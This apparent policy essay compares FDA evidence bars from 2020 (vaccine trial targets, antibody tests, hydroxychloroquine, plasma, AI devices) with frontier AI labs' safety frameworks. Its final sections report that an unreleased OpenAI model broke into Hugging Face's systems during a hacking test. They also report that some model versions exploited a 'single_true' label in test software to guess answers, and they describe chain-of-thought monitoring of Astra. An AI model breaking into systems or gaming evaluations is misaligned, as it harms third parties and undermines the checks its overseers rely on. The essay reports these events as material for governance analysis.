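Outside experts criticized Pfizer's plan to first analyze its results after 32 cases. Science reported that several other makers planned to wait for about 50. The FDA required every interim analysis to meet the same statistical standard, which protected against a vaccine passing by luck. A vaccine with 50% efficacy had only about a 5% chance of succeeding at 32 cases. But 32 cases would be too few to show much about how well the vaccine worked in older people or against severe disease, even if its overall efficacy looked high.

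Ugur Sahin, the head of BioNTech, told Science that the companies had chosen 32 because they expected cases to come slowly, and waiting months for another 30 seemed wrong if the vaccine already looked excellent. By mid-October the epidemic was growing fast at many of the trial's sites, and confirmed cases among volunteers had risen from one or two a day to as many as ten or more. The extra 30 cases would have taken two weeks to a month at the old rate, but only three days at ten a day.

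The companies and the FDA agreed to move the first look to 62 cases or more. Kathrin Jansen, who led Pfizer's vaccine research, said the FDA had strongly recommended a later first look, while Sahin called the change the companies' own decision. Both accounts can be true, because the FDA's advice was not an order and the surge in cases had removed most of the companies' reason to resist it.

While the companies waited for the FDA to approve the change, they took the less usual step of storing nasal swabs from volunteers with symptoms without testing them. This kept the trial from confirming 32 cases, the point at which the old plan would have required the companies to report the result to the FDA. When testing resumed, the count passed 62 and reached 94 before the monitoring board met.

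Changing an analysis plan during a trial is dangerous if anyone involved knows which way the results are going. Here, the staff making the change were blinded, and the board had not yet reviewed efficacy. The change also did not make the test easier to pass by luck. Still, the companies controlled when cases entered the count, so even a carefully designed event-driven trial leaves a company some control over when it announces results.

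The companies announced the result six days after the presidential election. The same day, President Trump accused Pfizer, the FDA and the Democrats of holding it back. The journal Science found no evidence that politics had played a part, and Pfizer and BioNTech denied it. Given how effective the vaccine turned out to be, it would almost certainly have passed an analysis at 32 cases, so the companies may well have missed a chance to announce earlier. But they could not have applied for authorization much sooner, because they did not expect to have the required two months of follow-up until the third week of November. Fink had advised companies in October to take that requirement into account when scheduling their interim analyses.

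### The results

BioNTech (2020) announced on 9 November that the vaccine was more than 90% effective, based on the first 94 cases. The announcement did not give the split between the trial groups, but an estimate above 90% means that at most eight of them were in the vaccine group. At 92 cases, the limit for success was 25 in the vaccine group. Langreth and colleagues reported that people had expected the first vaccines to be 60% to 70% effective.

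The final analysis included 170 cases, a few more than planned. Eight were in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, which gave an efficacy of 95% (range 90.3% to 97.6%). Nine of the ten severe cases that began after the first dose were in the placebo group.

Moderna's first result was close to that of its full trial. The Scientist's *Pfizer’s COVID-19 Vaccine 90 Percent Effective* reports 94.5% efficacy based on 95 cases, which implies about five cases in the vaccine group. *mRNA-Based Vaccine for COVID-19* lists 94.1% efficacy for the full trial of 30,000 people.

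The German company CureVac's result fell just short of the target. A vaccine can narrowly miss the target and still plainly work, like the earlier example with an estimate of 45% and a lower bound of 40%. Without a published target, a company with such a result could argue that protecting nearly half of the people at risk is good enough in a pandemic. With a published target, it could still make that argument, but it would have to ask openly for an exception.

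AstraZeneca pooled trial results from different dosing regimens, and critics disputed both the pooling and the way the company released its data. Pooling can change whether a vaccine meets a fixed target. Suppose that with one regimen there are 45 cases in the vaccine group and 75 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 40%, and with another there are 5 and 50, an efficacy of 90%. Together they give 50 cases against 125, an efficacy of 60% with a lower bound of about 45%. The pooled result meets both of the FDA's thresholds, although the first regimen fails the 50% test and neither regimen has an efficacy of 60%. A fixed target therefore also needs a rule, set before the results are known, about which volunteers and doses count towards the figure.

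### Did the target change anything?

Pfizer's vaccine would have passed on efficacy if the FDA had required a lower bound anywhere from zero to 90%. Moderna's estimate was also so far above 50% that a somewhat higher or lower minimum would not have changed the result.

The bar still mattered, because in July 2020 nobody knew that the leading vaccines would do so well. If Pfizer's vaccine had been 60% effective, at the bottom of the range people expected, its trial would have had about a 13% chance of failing. The company had to plan for that possibility, and the FDA's figures had their clearest effect on that plan.

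The 30% lower bound made the trials considerably larger. To have a 90% chance of success with a vaccine that is truly 60% effective, a company needs about 53 cases to show that the vaccine does better than nothing, and about 150 to show that efficacy is above 30%. These rough figures assume no interim analyses, but the second is close to what Pfizer planned.

More cases also meant more information about particular groups. In the final analysis, one vaccinated person aged 65 or over had fallen ill, compared with 19 on placebo. With a third as many cases, that comparison would have rested on about seven people. Even in the full trial, only five people aged 75 and over fell ill, all on placebo, which is too few to rule out the possibility that the vaccine didn't work in that group.

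The companies may well have run much the same trials without a published number. They needed a convincing trial to win a licence and to persuade doctors and governments to use the vaccine. Moderna's choice of a demanding first interim analysis suggests that a company may set itself a harder test than its regulator does. Regulators were also shaping the trials in private. The amendment log in Pfizer (2020) records changes to the rules on who could take part that followed regulators' feedback in May, seven weeks before the FDA published its guidance.

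But the objection is stronger for the type of trial than for its size. Pfizer's formal test was against 30%, the same figure as in the guidance. A company choosing its own figure could have tested against zero, which the FDA allowed for secondary measures. When the main trial began in late July, Pfizer and BioNTech announced that its protocol followed all of the FDA's guidance on trial design, according to a copy of the press release on Pipeline Review. The match with the guidance is fairly strong evidence that the 30% figure came from outside the company. It does not prove that publishing the guidance mattered, because the FDA could have given every company the same figure in confidence.

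Pfizer's choice of a 32-case interim analysis suggests that a company may use the discretion a standard leaves it. The FDA's June guidance set a statistical standard for interim analyses but no minimum number of cases, and Pfizer chose to do one very early. The FDA then had to argue for a later analysis while the trial was under way. A published minimum would have settled the question in June, though the agency could hardly have foreseen every such choice.

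A target that looks rigorous can also produce no evidence if nobody can run the trial. In 2020 the virus was spreading fast and few people had immunity, so cases came quickly. But in April 2026, Pfizer and BioNTech halted a trial that the FDA had required in healthy adults aged 50 to 64. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Pfizer and BioNTech Pause Covid Vaccine Study Following Low Enrollment Totals* (2026) reported that the trial needed 25,000 to 30,000 people, but more than 80% of those who volunteered failed the first screening. The rules excluded anyone with common conditions such as high blood pressure or diabetes.

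The shared target helped less than one might expect in comparing vaccines, because the FDA had left companies some choice of main measure and theirs differed. Pfizer counted illness from seven days after the second dose. During the trial it added a second count from 14 days, which BioNTech said would help align the data across vaccine studies. Pfizer's main definition of a case also left out several symptoms on the FDA's recommended list, including fatigue, headache and a runny nose. A person with a positive test and only a headache would have counted as a case under the FDA's definition but not under Pfizer's.

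These differences could not have turned a failure into a 95% success, but they do make it unwise to rank Pfizer's 95% above Moderna's 94.1%, especially because the uncertainty range around Pfizer's figure alone is more than seven percentage points wide. The FDA had warned that standard measures would help comparisons only if the trials and the volunteers were also similar. The common standard did allow a simpler comparison, between each vaccine and the same minimum.

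The fixed target's effect on public confidence is the hardest to establish. Fink's October presentation named public trust as one of the FDA's aims, but that doesn't show the target increased trust, and people had many other reasons to trust or distrust the vaccines. Publishing the figures did at least limit what anyone could plausibly allege. When Trump claimed that the result had been held back, outsiders could look up the two thresholds and read the revised plan in the protocol Pfizer had posted online.

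Outsiders could not yet check the result itself. The November announcement did not say how the cases were divided between the vaccine and placebo groups or give a range of uncertainty, and Sahin and Jansen said that even they had not received the exact numbers. For a short time, the public knew the exact target but had only the companies' word, based on what the monitoring board had told them, that the vaccine had met it. Once the full counts came out, readers could calculate the 95% efficacy themselves by comparing the 8 cases in the vaccine group with the 162 in the placebo group, since the groups were nearly equal in size.

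## What happened where the FDA's own bar was lower or missing?

The leading vaccines did so well that their results alone cannot show how much the FDA's efficacy bar helped. Some of the agency's other decisions in 2020 are more informative. It let companies sell antibody tests and authorized two COVID-19 treatments without first setting a minimum result, like the 50% efficacy it asked of vaccines. Tests and treatments differ from vaccines, but the agency and the emergency were the same, so comparing them with vaccines is closer to a controlled experiment than comparing vaccines with AI models.

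### Antibody tests on the makers' word

An antibody test checks the blood for proteins that the immune system makes after an infection. It can show that a person has had the virus, but not reliably whether they have it now. On 16 March 2020 the FDA announced that companies could sell these tests without an EUA if they validated the test, notified the agency, and made sure that test reports carried certain warnings, including that the FDA had not reviewed the test. Two FDA officials later described these conditions in an article excerpted in Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA’s Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests*. The policy restricted the tests to laboratories certified for complex work, and tests sold for home use still needed an EUA.

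Within two weeks 37 manufacturers had notified the FDA, and by the end of April 164 had, according to Fierce Biotech. West, Kobokovich and colleagues (2021), in *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19*, count more than 175 tests that entered the market. Some sellers were established diagnostics companies, while others had been marketing scar lotion. The FDA listed the tests on its website, which West and colleagues think gave them unearned legitimacy. One company, Bodysphere, falsely announced that it had an EUA. The city of Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests whose maker advertised a specificity of 97%, when the true figure was close to 20%.

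In *Evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 serology assays reveals a range of test performance*, Whitman, Hiatt and colleagues (2020) compared 12 antibody tests they could get in early April. To look for false positives, they used 108 blood samples donated before July 2018, when nobody could have had COVID-19. The tests wrongly flagged between 0 and 17 of these samples, so their specificity (the share of people without antibodies whom a test correctly calls negative) ranged from 84.3% to 100%. Only four of the 12 had a specificity above 95% and also came up positive in more than 80% of the samples taken from infected patients 16 or more days after their symptoms began.

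Ten of the tests were strips that show a line if the blood contains antibodies, and someone has to decide whether a very faint line counts as positive. When Whitman and colleagues treated the faintest lines as negative, average specificity rose from 94.2% to 98.1%, but the share of infected patients' samples that tested positive fell from 67.2% to 57.8%. A company validating its own strip could therefore choose the reading rule that gave it the better figure to advertise.

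### How a modest error rate misleads

Suppose 1,000 people take the least specific of those 12 tests, made by DeepBlue, and 5% of them, or 50 people, have had the virus. The test detected antibodies in 10 of 11 samples taken more than 20 days after symptoms began, so it should find about 45 of the 50. It also wrongly flags about 16% of the other 950, which is 150 people. Of the 195 people who test positive, only 45 have had the virus, or 23%. That share is the test's positive predictive value:

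Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of the people tested who have had the virus. When it is low, people who never had the virus far outnumber those who did, so even a small error rate among them produces many false positives. The table compares the DeepBlue test with three that the FDA later authorized. The accuracy figures for the ADVAITE and Abbott tests come from the FDA's *EUA Authorized Serology Test Performance*. The figures for the Cellex test, the first antibody test to get an EUA, come from the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *FDA publishes first validation results of COVID-19 serology tests*.

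| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Predictive value if 5% have had the virus | Predictive value if 20% have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepBlue | 90.9% | 84.3% | 23% | 59% |
| ADVAITE RapCov | 90.0% | 95.2% | 50% | 82% |
| Cellex | 93.8% | 96.0% | 55% | 85% |
| Abbott AdviseDx IgG II (Alinity) | 98.1% | 99.6% | 93% | 98% |

These errors mattered because several governments were considering "immunity passports", which would have exempted people with antibodies from restrictions. If officials had issued passports based on the DeepBlue test when 5% of people had been infected, about three in four passports would have gone to people who had never had the virus. Scientists also did not yet know how well antibodies protected the people who did have them.

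### The reversal in May

On 4 May, seven weeks after opening the market, the FDA told commercial manufacturers to apply for an EUA and submit their data within ten business days. It also published minimums of 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, which companies had to support with at least 30 positive and 75 negative samples.

The new bar was low. The ADVAITE test's accuracy is almost exactly at that bar, and where 5% of people have had the virus, half of its positive results are wrong. Shah and Shuren warned in *Insight into FDA’s Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*, published on the day of the change, that even a high-performing test could give as many false results as true ones where infections were rare. They suggested some people might need a second test. If two tests with ADVAITE's accuracy make their mistakes independently, a second positive result raises the chance that the person has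 had the virus from 50% to about 95%.

The vaccine guidance, issued eight weeks later, was stricter about uncertainty because it also set a minimum for the lower confidence bound. The FDA authorized the ADVAITE test even though its specificity was estimated from 104 samples and could plausibly be as low as 89%. West and colleagues want at least 100 positive and 100 negative samples in future, and more if possible.

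The government also stopped relying on the companies' own figures. The National Cancer Institute began testing kits on a standard panel of 30 positive and 80 negative samples, the first time the federal government had evaluated tests itself to inform the FDA's authorizations. By October 2021, 37 kits had an EUA and 65 had fallen short of the required level, according to *Evaluation of the analytical performance of anti-SARS-CoV-2 antibody test kits*. The institute's results also led the FDA to withdraw the EUA for a test made by Chembio.

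By February 2021 the FDA had removed 225 tests from its website, sent 15 warning letters and put 88 firms on an import alert, which lets officials stop their shipments at the border. A company could lose its listing for failing to apply for an EUA as well as for selling an inaccurate test, so these figures don't measure inaccuracy alone. West and colleagues point out that the FDA never recalled the tests already sold, so clinics could keep using any bad ones they had.

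Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, who led the FDA's work on medical devices and on diagnostic tests, wrote that month that the March policy was "flawed" and that, knowing what they now knew, they would not have let companies sell antibody tests without FDA review and authorization. According to MedTech Dive, they also believed government officials had helped to flood the market by promoting the tests as a way to reopen the economy.

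The FDA had good reason to move fast on antibody tests, because the country had lost time in February when public health laboratories could not yet use tests for the virus itself. Shah and Shuren argued that early access to antibody tests let researchers start measuring how far the virus had spread, and that several laboratories had checked commercial tests before choosing one. Shuren and Stenzel added that false claims had been much less common among companies selling tests for the virus itself.

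The argument about measuring spread works better for surveys than for individuals. In a town where 5% of people have had the virus, about 19.5% would test positive on the DeepBlue test. A researcher who knows the test's error rates can work back to the true figure: (19.5 − 15.7) ÷ (90.9 − 15.7) is about 0.05. Someone with a single positive result can't make that correction. Even for surveys, the correction depends on the error rates, which in March came mainly from the manufacturer.

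The March policy had three of the five properties of a bar, since an outside body had set it in advance and in public. But the policy attached no number to "validated", so nobody could measure whether a test met it, and the manufacturer decided. In March there were too few samples from recovered patients to set a demanding minimum for sensitivity, but any laboratory with blood stored from before the pandemic could measure specificity. The FDA could probably have published a minimum for specificity seven weeks sooner. It introduced its numbers and its own review together in May, so we cannot tell from this episode how much each contributed.

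### Hydroxychloroquine and the legal minimum

For treatments, the FDA used the statute's own standard, which requires that it be reasonable to believe that a product "may be effective" and that its benefits outweigh its risks. On 28 March 2020 the agency concluded that hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two old malaria drugs, met that standard. The EUA covered hospital patients who could not join a clinical trial, and the drugs came from the government's emergency stockpile.

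The FDA's (2020) memorandum, attached to its later revocation letter, lists what the agency knew in March. The drugs acted against the virus in laboratory cell cultures. A brief report on 100 patients in China described better results than in an unspecified control group. French researchers had seen virus levels fall over six days in 20 patients, compared with a non-randomized control group. Some countries already recommended the drugs for COVID-19, and doctors had long experience of their side effects.

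The case for the drugs therefore depended on three assumptions: that a safe dose was strong enough to act on the virus in the body, that patients who took it cleared the virus faster, and that faster clearance made them better. The first two soon looked doubtful. The FDA's pharmacologists recalculated the concentrations and found that the recommended doses were unlikely to affect the virus, while much larger ones would be too toxic. In a randomized trial of 150 hospital patients, those on hydroxychloroquine did not clear the virus sooner.

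The British RECOVERY trial then tested directly whether the drug saved lives. It assigned 1,542 hospital patients to hydroxychloroquine and 3,132 to usual care. In the preliminary results, 25.7% of the hydroxychloroquine group had died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of the usual-care group. That difference could be due to chance, but the data were consistent with anything from a 2% lower death rate on the drug to a 26% higher one, which ruled out a worthwhile benefit. The FDA revoked the EUA on 15 June, eleven weeks after issuing it.

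In that time the stockpile had sent about 2.4 million courses of hydroxychloroquine to state and local authorities. Doctors were supposed to report each patient's outcome, but by late May the government had outcomes for only 1,763 patients, fewer than one for every thousand courses. Nobody knew how many courses had reached hospitals. About 32% of the reported patients had died, but without similar untreated patients for comparison, nobody could tell whether the drug had affected that rate. RECOVERY settled the question with fewer than 5,000 patients because it had assigned them at random.

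The FDA defended its original decision as reasonable on the evidence of the time. Doctors were already prescribing the drugs widely, which made them harder to get for patients taking them for approved uses and for researchers who needed them for trials. Supplying hospitals from the stockpile could ease that shortage, and hospital staff could watch for heart problems. This is a fair defence of providing the drug, but a weaker defence of the FDA's plan for learning from its use. The FDA wrote in its own memorandum that only randomized trials could show whether the drugs helped these patients, which was equally true in March.

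The standard here was public, older than the data, and written by Congress, but it was not measurable, so two careful officials could read the same French report and disagree about whether a drug "may be effective". The FDA was also less independent here than in the vaccine decisions. The request came from the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which belongs to the same government department as the FDA, and President Trump had repeatedly promoted the drugs. The Nation Thailand's *FDA revokes emergency authorization for antimalarial drugs touted by Trump* (2020) mentions harsh criticism that the agency had put politics ahead of science. Whether or not the criticism was fair, the FDA had no published figure to cite in response, whereas in the October dispute over vaccines it could cite its two months of follow-up.

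### Convalescent plasma and the wrong 35%

Convalescent plasma is the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from a disease. Doctors give it to patients in the hope that its antibodies will help. From April 2020 American hospitals could get it through a national access programme led by the Mayo Clinic, and by late August more than 70,000 patients had received it. The programme had no untreated comparison group. The FDA at first held back an EUA because it lacked strong evidence that plasma worked. West and colleagues note that Trump condemned this decision. The FDA issued an EUA on 23 August.

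The Mayo researchers had no untreated group, so they compared patients who happened to receive plasma with many antibodies to patients who received plasma with few. Within a week, 8.9% of the first group and 13.7% of the second had died, a relative reduction of 35% but an absolute difference of about five deaths per 100 patients. When Stephen Hahn, the FDA's commissioner, announced the authorization at the White House, he said that plasma would have saved 35 of 100 people sick with COVID-19. That was about seven times what those figures implied, and the comparison could not show how patients would have done without any plasma. Hahn wrote the next day that the criticism was "entirely justified" and that he should have described a relative reduction.

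The plasma decision most clearly lacked a standard set before the data came in. In the vaccine trials, everyone knew beforehand which groups the researchers would compare, what they would count and what result would be enough. The FDA had published no such target for plasma, and judged it on comparisons within a programme meant mainly to give patients access.

Wide access also made better evidence harder to get. Patients who are sure to get plasma have little reason to join a trial that offers only a chance of it, and several American trials recruited slowly. In Britain, the RECOVERY trial randomly assigned more than 11,000 hospital patients to plasma or usual care, and results published in 2021 showed that 24% of each group had died within 28 days. By then the FDA had limited its EUA to antibody-rich plasma for hospital patients early in their illness. Later trials found that such plasma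 helped some people who received it soon after falling ill. If even a tenth of the first 70,000 patients had been in a randomized trial, doctors might have learned much sooner whom plasma could help.

Plasma's defenders could point to its long history of use against other infections and its fairly low rate of serious reactions. The argument that patients had no other treatment was weaker than in March, because RECOVERY had found in June that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator.

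### AI medical devices

The FDA has also accepted limited evidence when there was no emergency. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for clinical trials linked to every AI medical device the agency had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. More than three-quarters of the devices were for radiology, where they help doctors read scans. The researchers found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices. Only three had a main outcome that patients would notice, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to function. Most of the others measured diagnostic accuracy.

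Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which doesn't require a new trial if the company can show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The older product may have qualified in the same way. The risk resembles the bio-creep that worried the FDA's vaccine officials, except that the first device in a chain may never have been tested for its effect on patients, whereas the first vaccine would have beaten a placebo.

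Two narrower reviews found similar gaps. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 668 of 691 devices had come through the 510(k) route, and randomized trials were reported for six. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found no reported clinical testing for 22.8% of the orthopaedic devices it covered.

All of this happened even though the 510(k) bar is external, public and fixed in advance, and the FDA decides whether a device has met it. A device must be "substantially equivalent" to another device. That phrase leaves room for judgement, but making it more exact would not help much, because it doesn't cover whether the device benefits patients. An outside judge can apply such a rule faithfully and still approve a product that helps no one.

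The figure of three may be too low, because Abulibdeh and colleagues could have missed unregistered studies and tests that companies kept private. They also did not check whether devices without AI had any better evidence. Not every device needs a trial that counts deaths. If software measures a heart chamber as accurately as a trained technician, and doctors already know how to use that measurement, a test of accuracy may be enough. The case for outcome trials is stronger when a device changes which patients get treatment.

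Speed has some value here too, since companies revise software so often that a version may be obsolete before its trial ends. Abulibdeh and colleagues accept this and propose checks on existing patient data before clearance, a study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and a compulsory trial of at least 2,000 afterwards to measure what happens to patients. Doctors could start using a device before its full benefit was known, but its maker would be required to measure that benefit. The FDA set no such condition on hydroxychloroquine and asked doctors only to report how their patients fared.

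## How do AI developers set their own bars, and who decides they are met?

Companies that release general-purpose AI models mostly answer to their own safety frameworks, whereas companies that sell AI medical devices must satisfy the FDA. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which covers earlier versions of these frameworks, lists twelve developers that have one. Three of the most closely watched are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

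All three companies work in much the same way. The developer describes a dangerous ability in words and chooses tests for it. Outsiders supply evidence and criticism, but the company's own leaders make the final decision about whether a model has the ability and whether the safeguards are good enough. The company also publishes a report.

### Thresholds in words

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It covers harm on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each kind of ability has a High threshold, for models that significantly increase an existing danger, and a Critical threshold, for models that create a new kind of danger. OpenAI promises safeguards for a High model before release. For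 a Critical model, it also promises them during development, because such a model could do serious damage before it is released.

A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets without human help, given only a general goal. This wording clearly excludes a chatbot that explains old flaws, but it doesn't specify how many systems count as "many".

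A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if it can replace the human experts whose scarcity now limits the development of such weapons. Anthropic defines these terms more closely than most companies do. There are perhaps a few hundred such experts in the world, the team using the model might have millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, and the weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Even with these definitions, whether a model could replace one of those experts cannot be determined from a test score.

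Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses severe risks from highly capable models and relies on Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas, which *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* lists among its main improvements. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

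### Who chooses the tests

OpenAI comes closest to the FDA's practice of naming a number in advance. It sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a given level of ability. One test has 322 questions on fixing problems in virology experiments. Its threshold is 31%, because about 80% of human experts score below that. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which accompanied OpenAI's newest model that September, Astra scored about 56%. It exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests for High biological ability, and OpenAI treated it as High.

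However, no single score is decisive, because OpenAI's advisers weigh the scores with everything else they know. Someone also has to decide how to count the scores. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% threshold. But it had refused to answer many questions, and counting refusals as correct raised its score to 90%. OpenAI used the higher figure because a model may know an answer it refuses to give. That was the cautious choice, but the company was free to use the lower figure, much as a maker of antibody tests could choose how to read a faint line.

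The tests for Critical biological ability are less settled. OpenAI introduced three new tests with Astra and kept one old one. It set the thresholds for the new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It called setting them difficult and expects to change them. Astra fell short of the threshold on all four tests. OpenAI also dropped two older tests. In one, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins bind to a target, without being told how many did. Some versions of the model inferred that only one did because a label in the test software contained "single_true".

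These tests count correct answers on tasks that experts believe are related to a danger, whereas a vaccine trial counts the illnesses that the vaccine is meant to prevent. OpenAI has to use a substitute of this kind because it cannot ethically test whether a novice can make a weapon. As a result, the choice of test matters as much as the choice of threshold, and the developer makes both choices.

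Anthropic's policy does not specify decisive tests in advance because the company thinks the field is moving too fast. Instead, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months with its evidence and argument about each danger. Google DeepMind combines early-warning tests with a broader assessment that ends in an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

### What counts as enough, and who decides

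OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that this phrase could apply to any dangerous ability at any level, and that OpenAI never states how sure it needs to be. The objection is sound as far as the public wording goes, since the rule doesn't define "sufficiently". OpenAI does have a more exact procedure, in which staff are supposed to choose a way to measure how well each safeguard works and a minimum level for it to reach. Those minimums might be demanding, but the company doesn't have to publish them.

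Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For novel weapons, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, which it says would probably require security good enough to resist well-funded groups. Anthropic itself plans only to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses of the model, and to advise policymakers on how to detect such threats early. It says it expects to meet its own recommendation for the lower weapons threshold, but does not say so for this one.

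Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally have the final say on whether to go ahead. If their case depends heavily on rivals' models already posing similar risks, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors and is meant to keep the company to its public mission.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the evidence and recommends a decision. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, appoints the group's members and makes the final decision, and can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". A committee of OpenAI's board oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. At Google DeepMind, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal governance body must approve a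 written safety case before a model's broad release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new governance section thin and criticizes the reliance on internal judgement.

The people who apply these bars also have a large say in rewriting them. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and the leadership decides whether to adopt them. In 2020, by contrast, Pfizer could lobby the FDA over its guidance but could not edit the text while its trial was running.

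### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI reserves the right to require weaker safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The reasoning is that one company's caution achieves less when the same ability is already available elsewhere. But the clause makes OpenAI's bar depend partly on what its least careful competitor does, and OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions are met.

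Anthropic's clause, by contrast, sets out when the company will hold back. It applies to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its AI-research threshold. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with such a model, it promises to delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic promises to match them, and to delay until it can.

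These promises do not cover the case where a rival with weaker safeguards is close behind, which may well be more likely than either of the situations they do cover. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing even where no promise applies, but it does not commit to doing so. It argues that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. This is a serious argument, but a company would find it easiest to make when competition is strongest.

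The table summarizes the three frameworks.

| | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Google DeepMind (version 3.1, April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of a threshold | Can replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel biological or chemical weapons | Can build zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help | Critical Capability Levels, for abilities that could lead to severe harm |
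| Tests | Not fixed in the policy; evidence appears in Risk Reports | Automated tests with indicative thresholds, then deeper studies | Early-warning tests and a broader assessment |
| Sufficient safeguards | "A strong argument", as a recommendation to the industry | Risk "sufficiently" minimized | A safety case, and a decision that the risk is acceptable |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, after advice; the board can reverse | An internal governance body |
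| Who changes the text | The board, on the executives' proposal, after consulting the trust | The leadership, after advice | The company |
| Rivals | Promises to delay if clearly ahead, or to match strong rivals | May lower safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them | Notes that security measures help fully only if the industry adopts them |

### Where outsiders come in

Anthropic has the most detailed arrangements for outside review. Its reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. Reviewers see a nearly complete version of the Risk Report and publish their views on its reasoning, its conclusions and the passages withheld from the public. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand a review. About once a year, a separate outside check covers only whether the company followed its own procedures.

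The timing limits what a reviewer can prevent. Anthropic's executives approve a Risk Report before it goes to the board and the trust. The reviewers receive it within a week of that approval and have 30 days to comment, so their verdict may arrive more than a month after the decision. Many of the models in the report will already be on sale. Anthropic hopes that reviewers will eventually finish before the board and the trust see the report.

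Anthropic must undergo a full review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need. Anthropic's own conclusion about whether it has crossed the AI-research threshold therefore helps determine whether it must admit a reviewer. It can also invite one voluntarily, as it did with METR. The disagreement in November 2026 over whether the company had crossed that threshold affected these duties and its promises about rivals, as well as how people described its models.

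OpenAI uses outside testers when it judges that a release warrants them and good ones are available. Google DeepMind says on its *Frontier Safety* page that it involves external parties "where required or appropriate".

### What OpenAI had promised about a Critical model

Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level in any category, so it was the first test of what the company had written about that level. In April 2025, when OpenAI had no such model, it wrote that it expected to update the framework before it had one. For cybersecurity, the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

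OpenAI had set the capability threshold and a drastic response to it more than a year in advance, but not the standard for what would be sufficient. The critique of the framework pointed out this gap at the time. A company that took the instruction literally would have had a strong reason to set the standard early, because reaching the threshold without one would mean stopping work on its best model.

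### August 2026

During a hacking test earlier that summer, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. On the evening of 6 August, it concluded from new test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

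OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, improved protection of the model's files against theft, and began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. The monitors read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts, and can alert staff to interrupt dangerous activity. The company also said it would ask government agencies and safety organizations to test the model.

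The written threshold deserves credit for this. OpenAI acted on a suspicion weeks before it was sure, and disclosed an awkward fact about a product it had not yet released. Without the threshold, it could have continued testing without telling anyone. But some of the caution came from the Hugging Face break-in, and the two causes are hard to separate. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company held back large training runs for future versions of Astra while it set higher requirements for their safety and security. OpenAI restarted one of those runs on 28 August.

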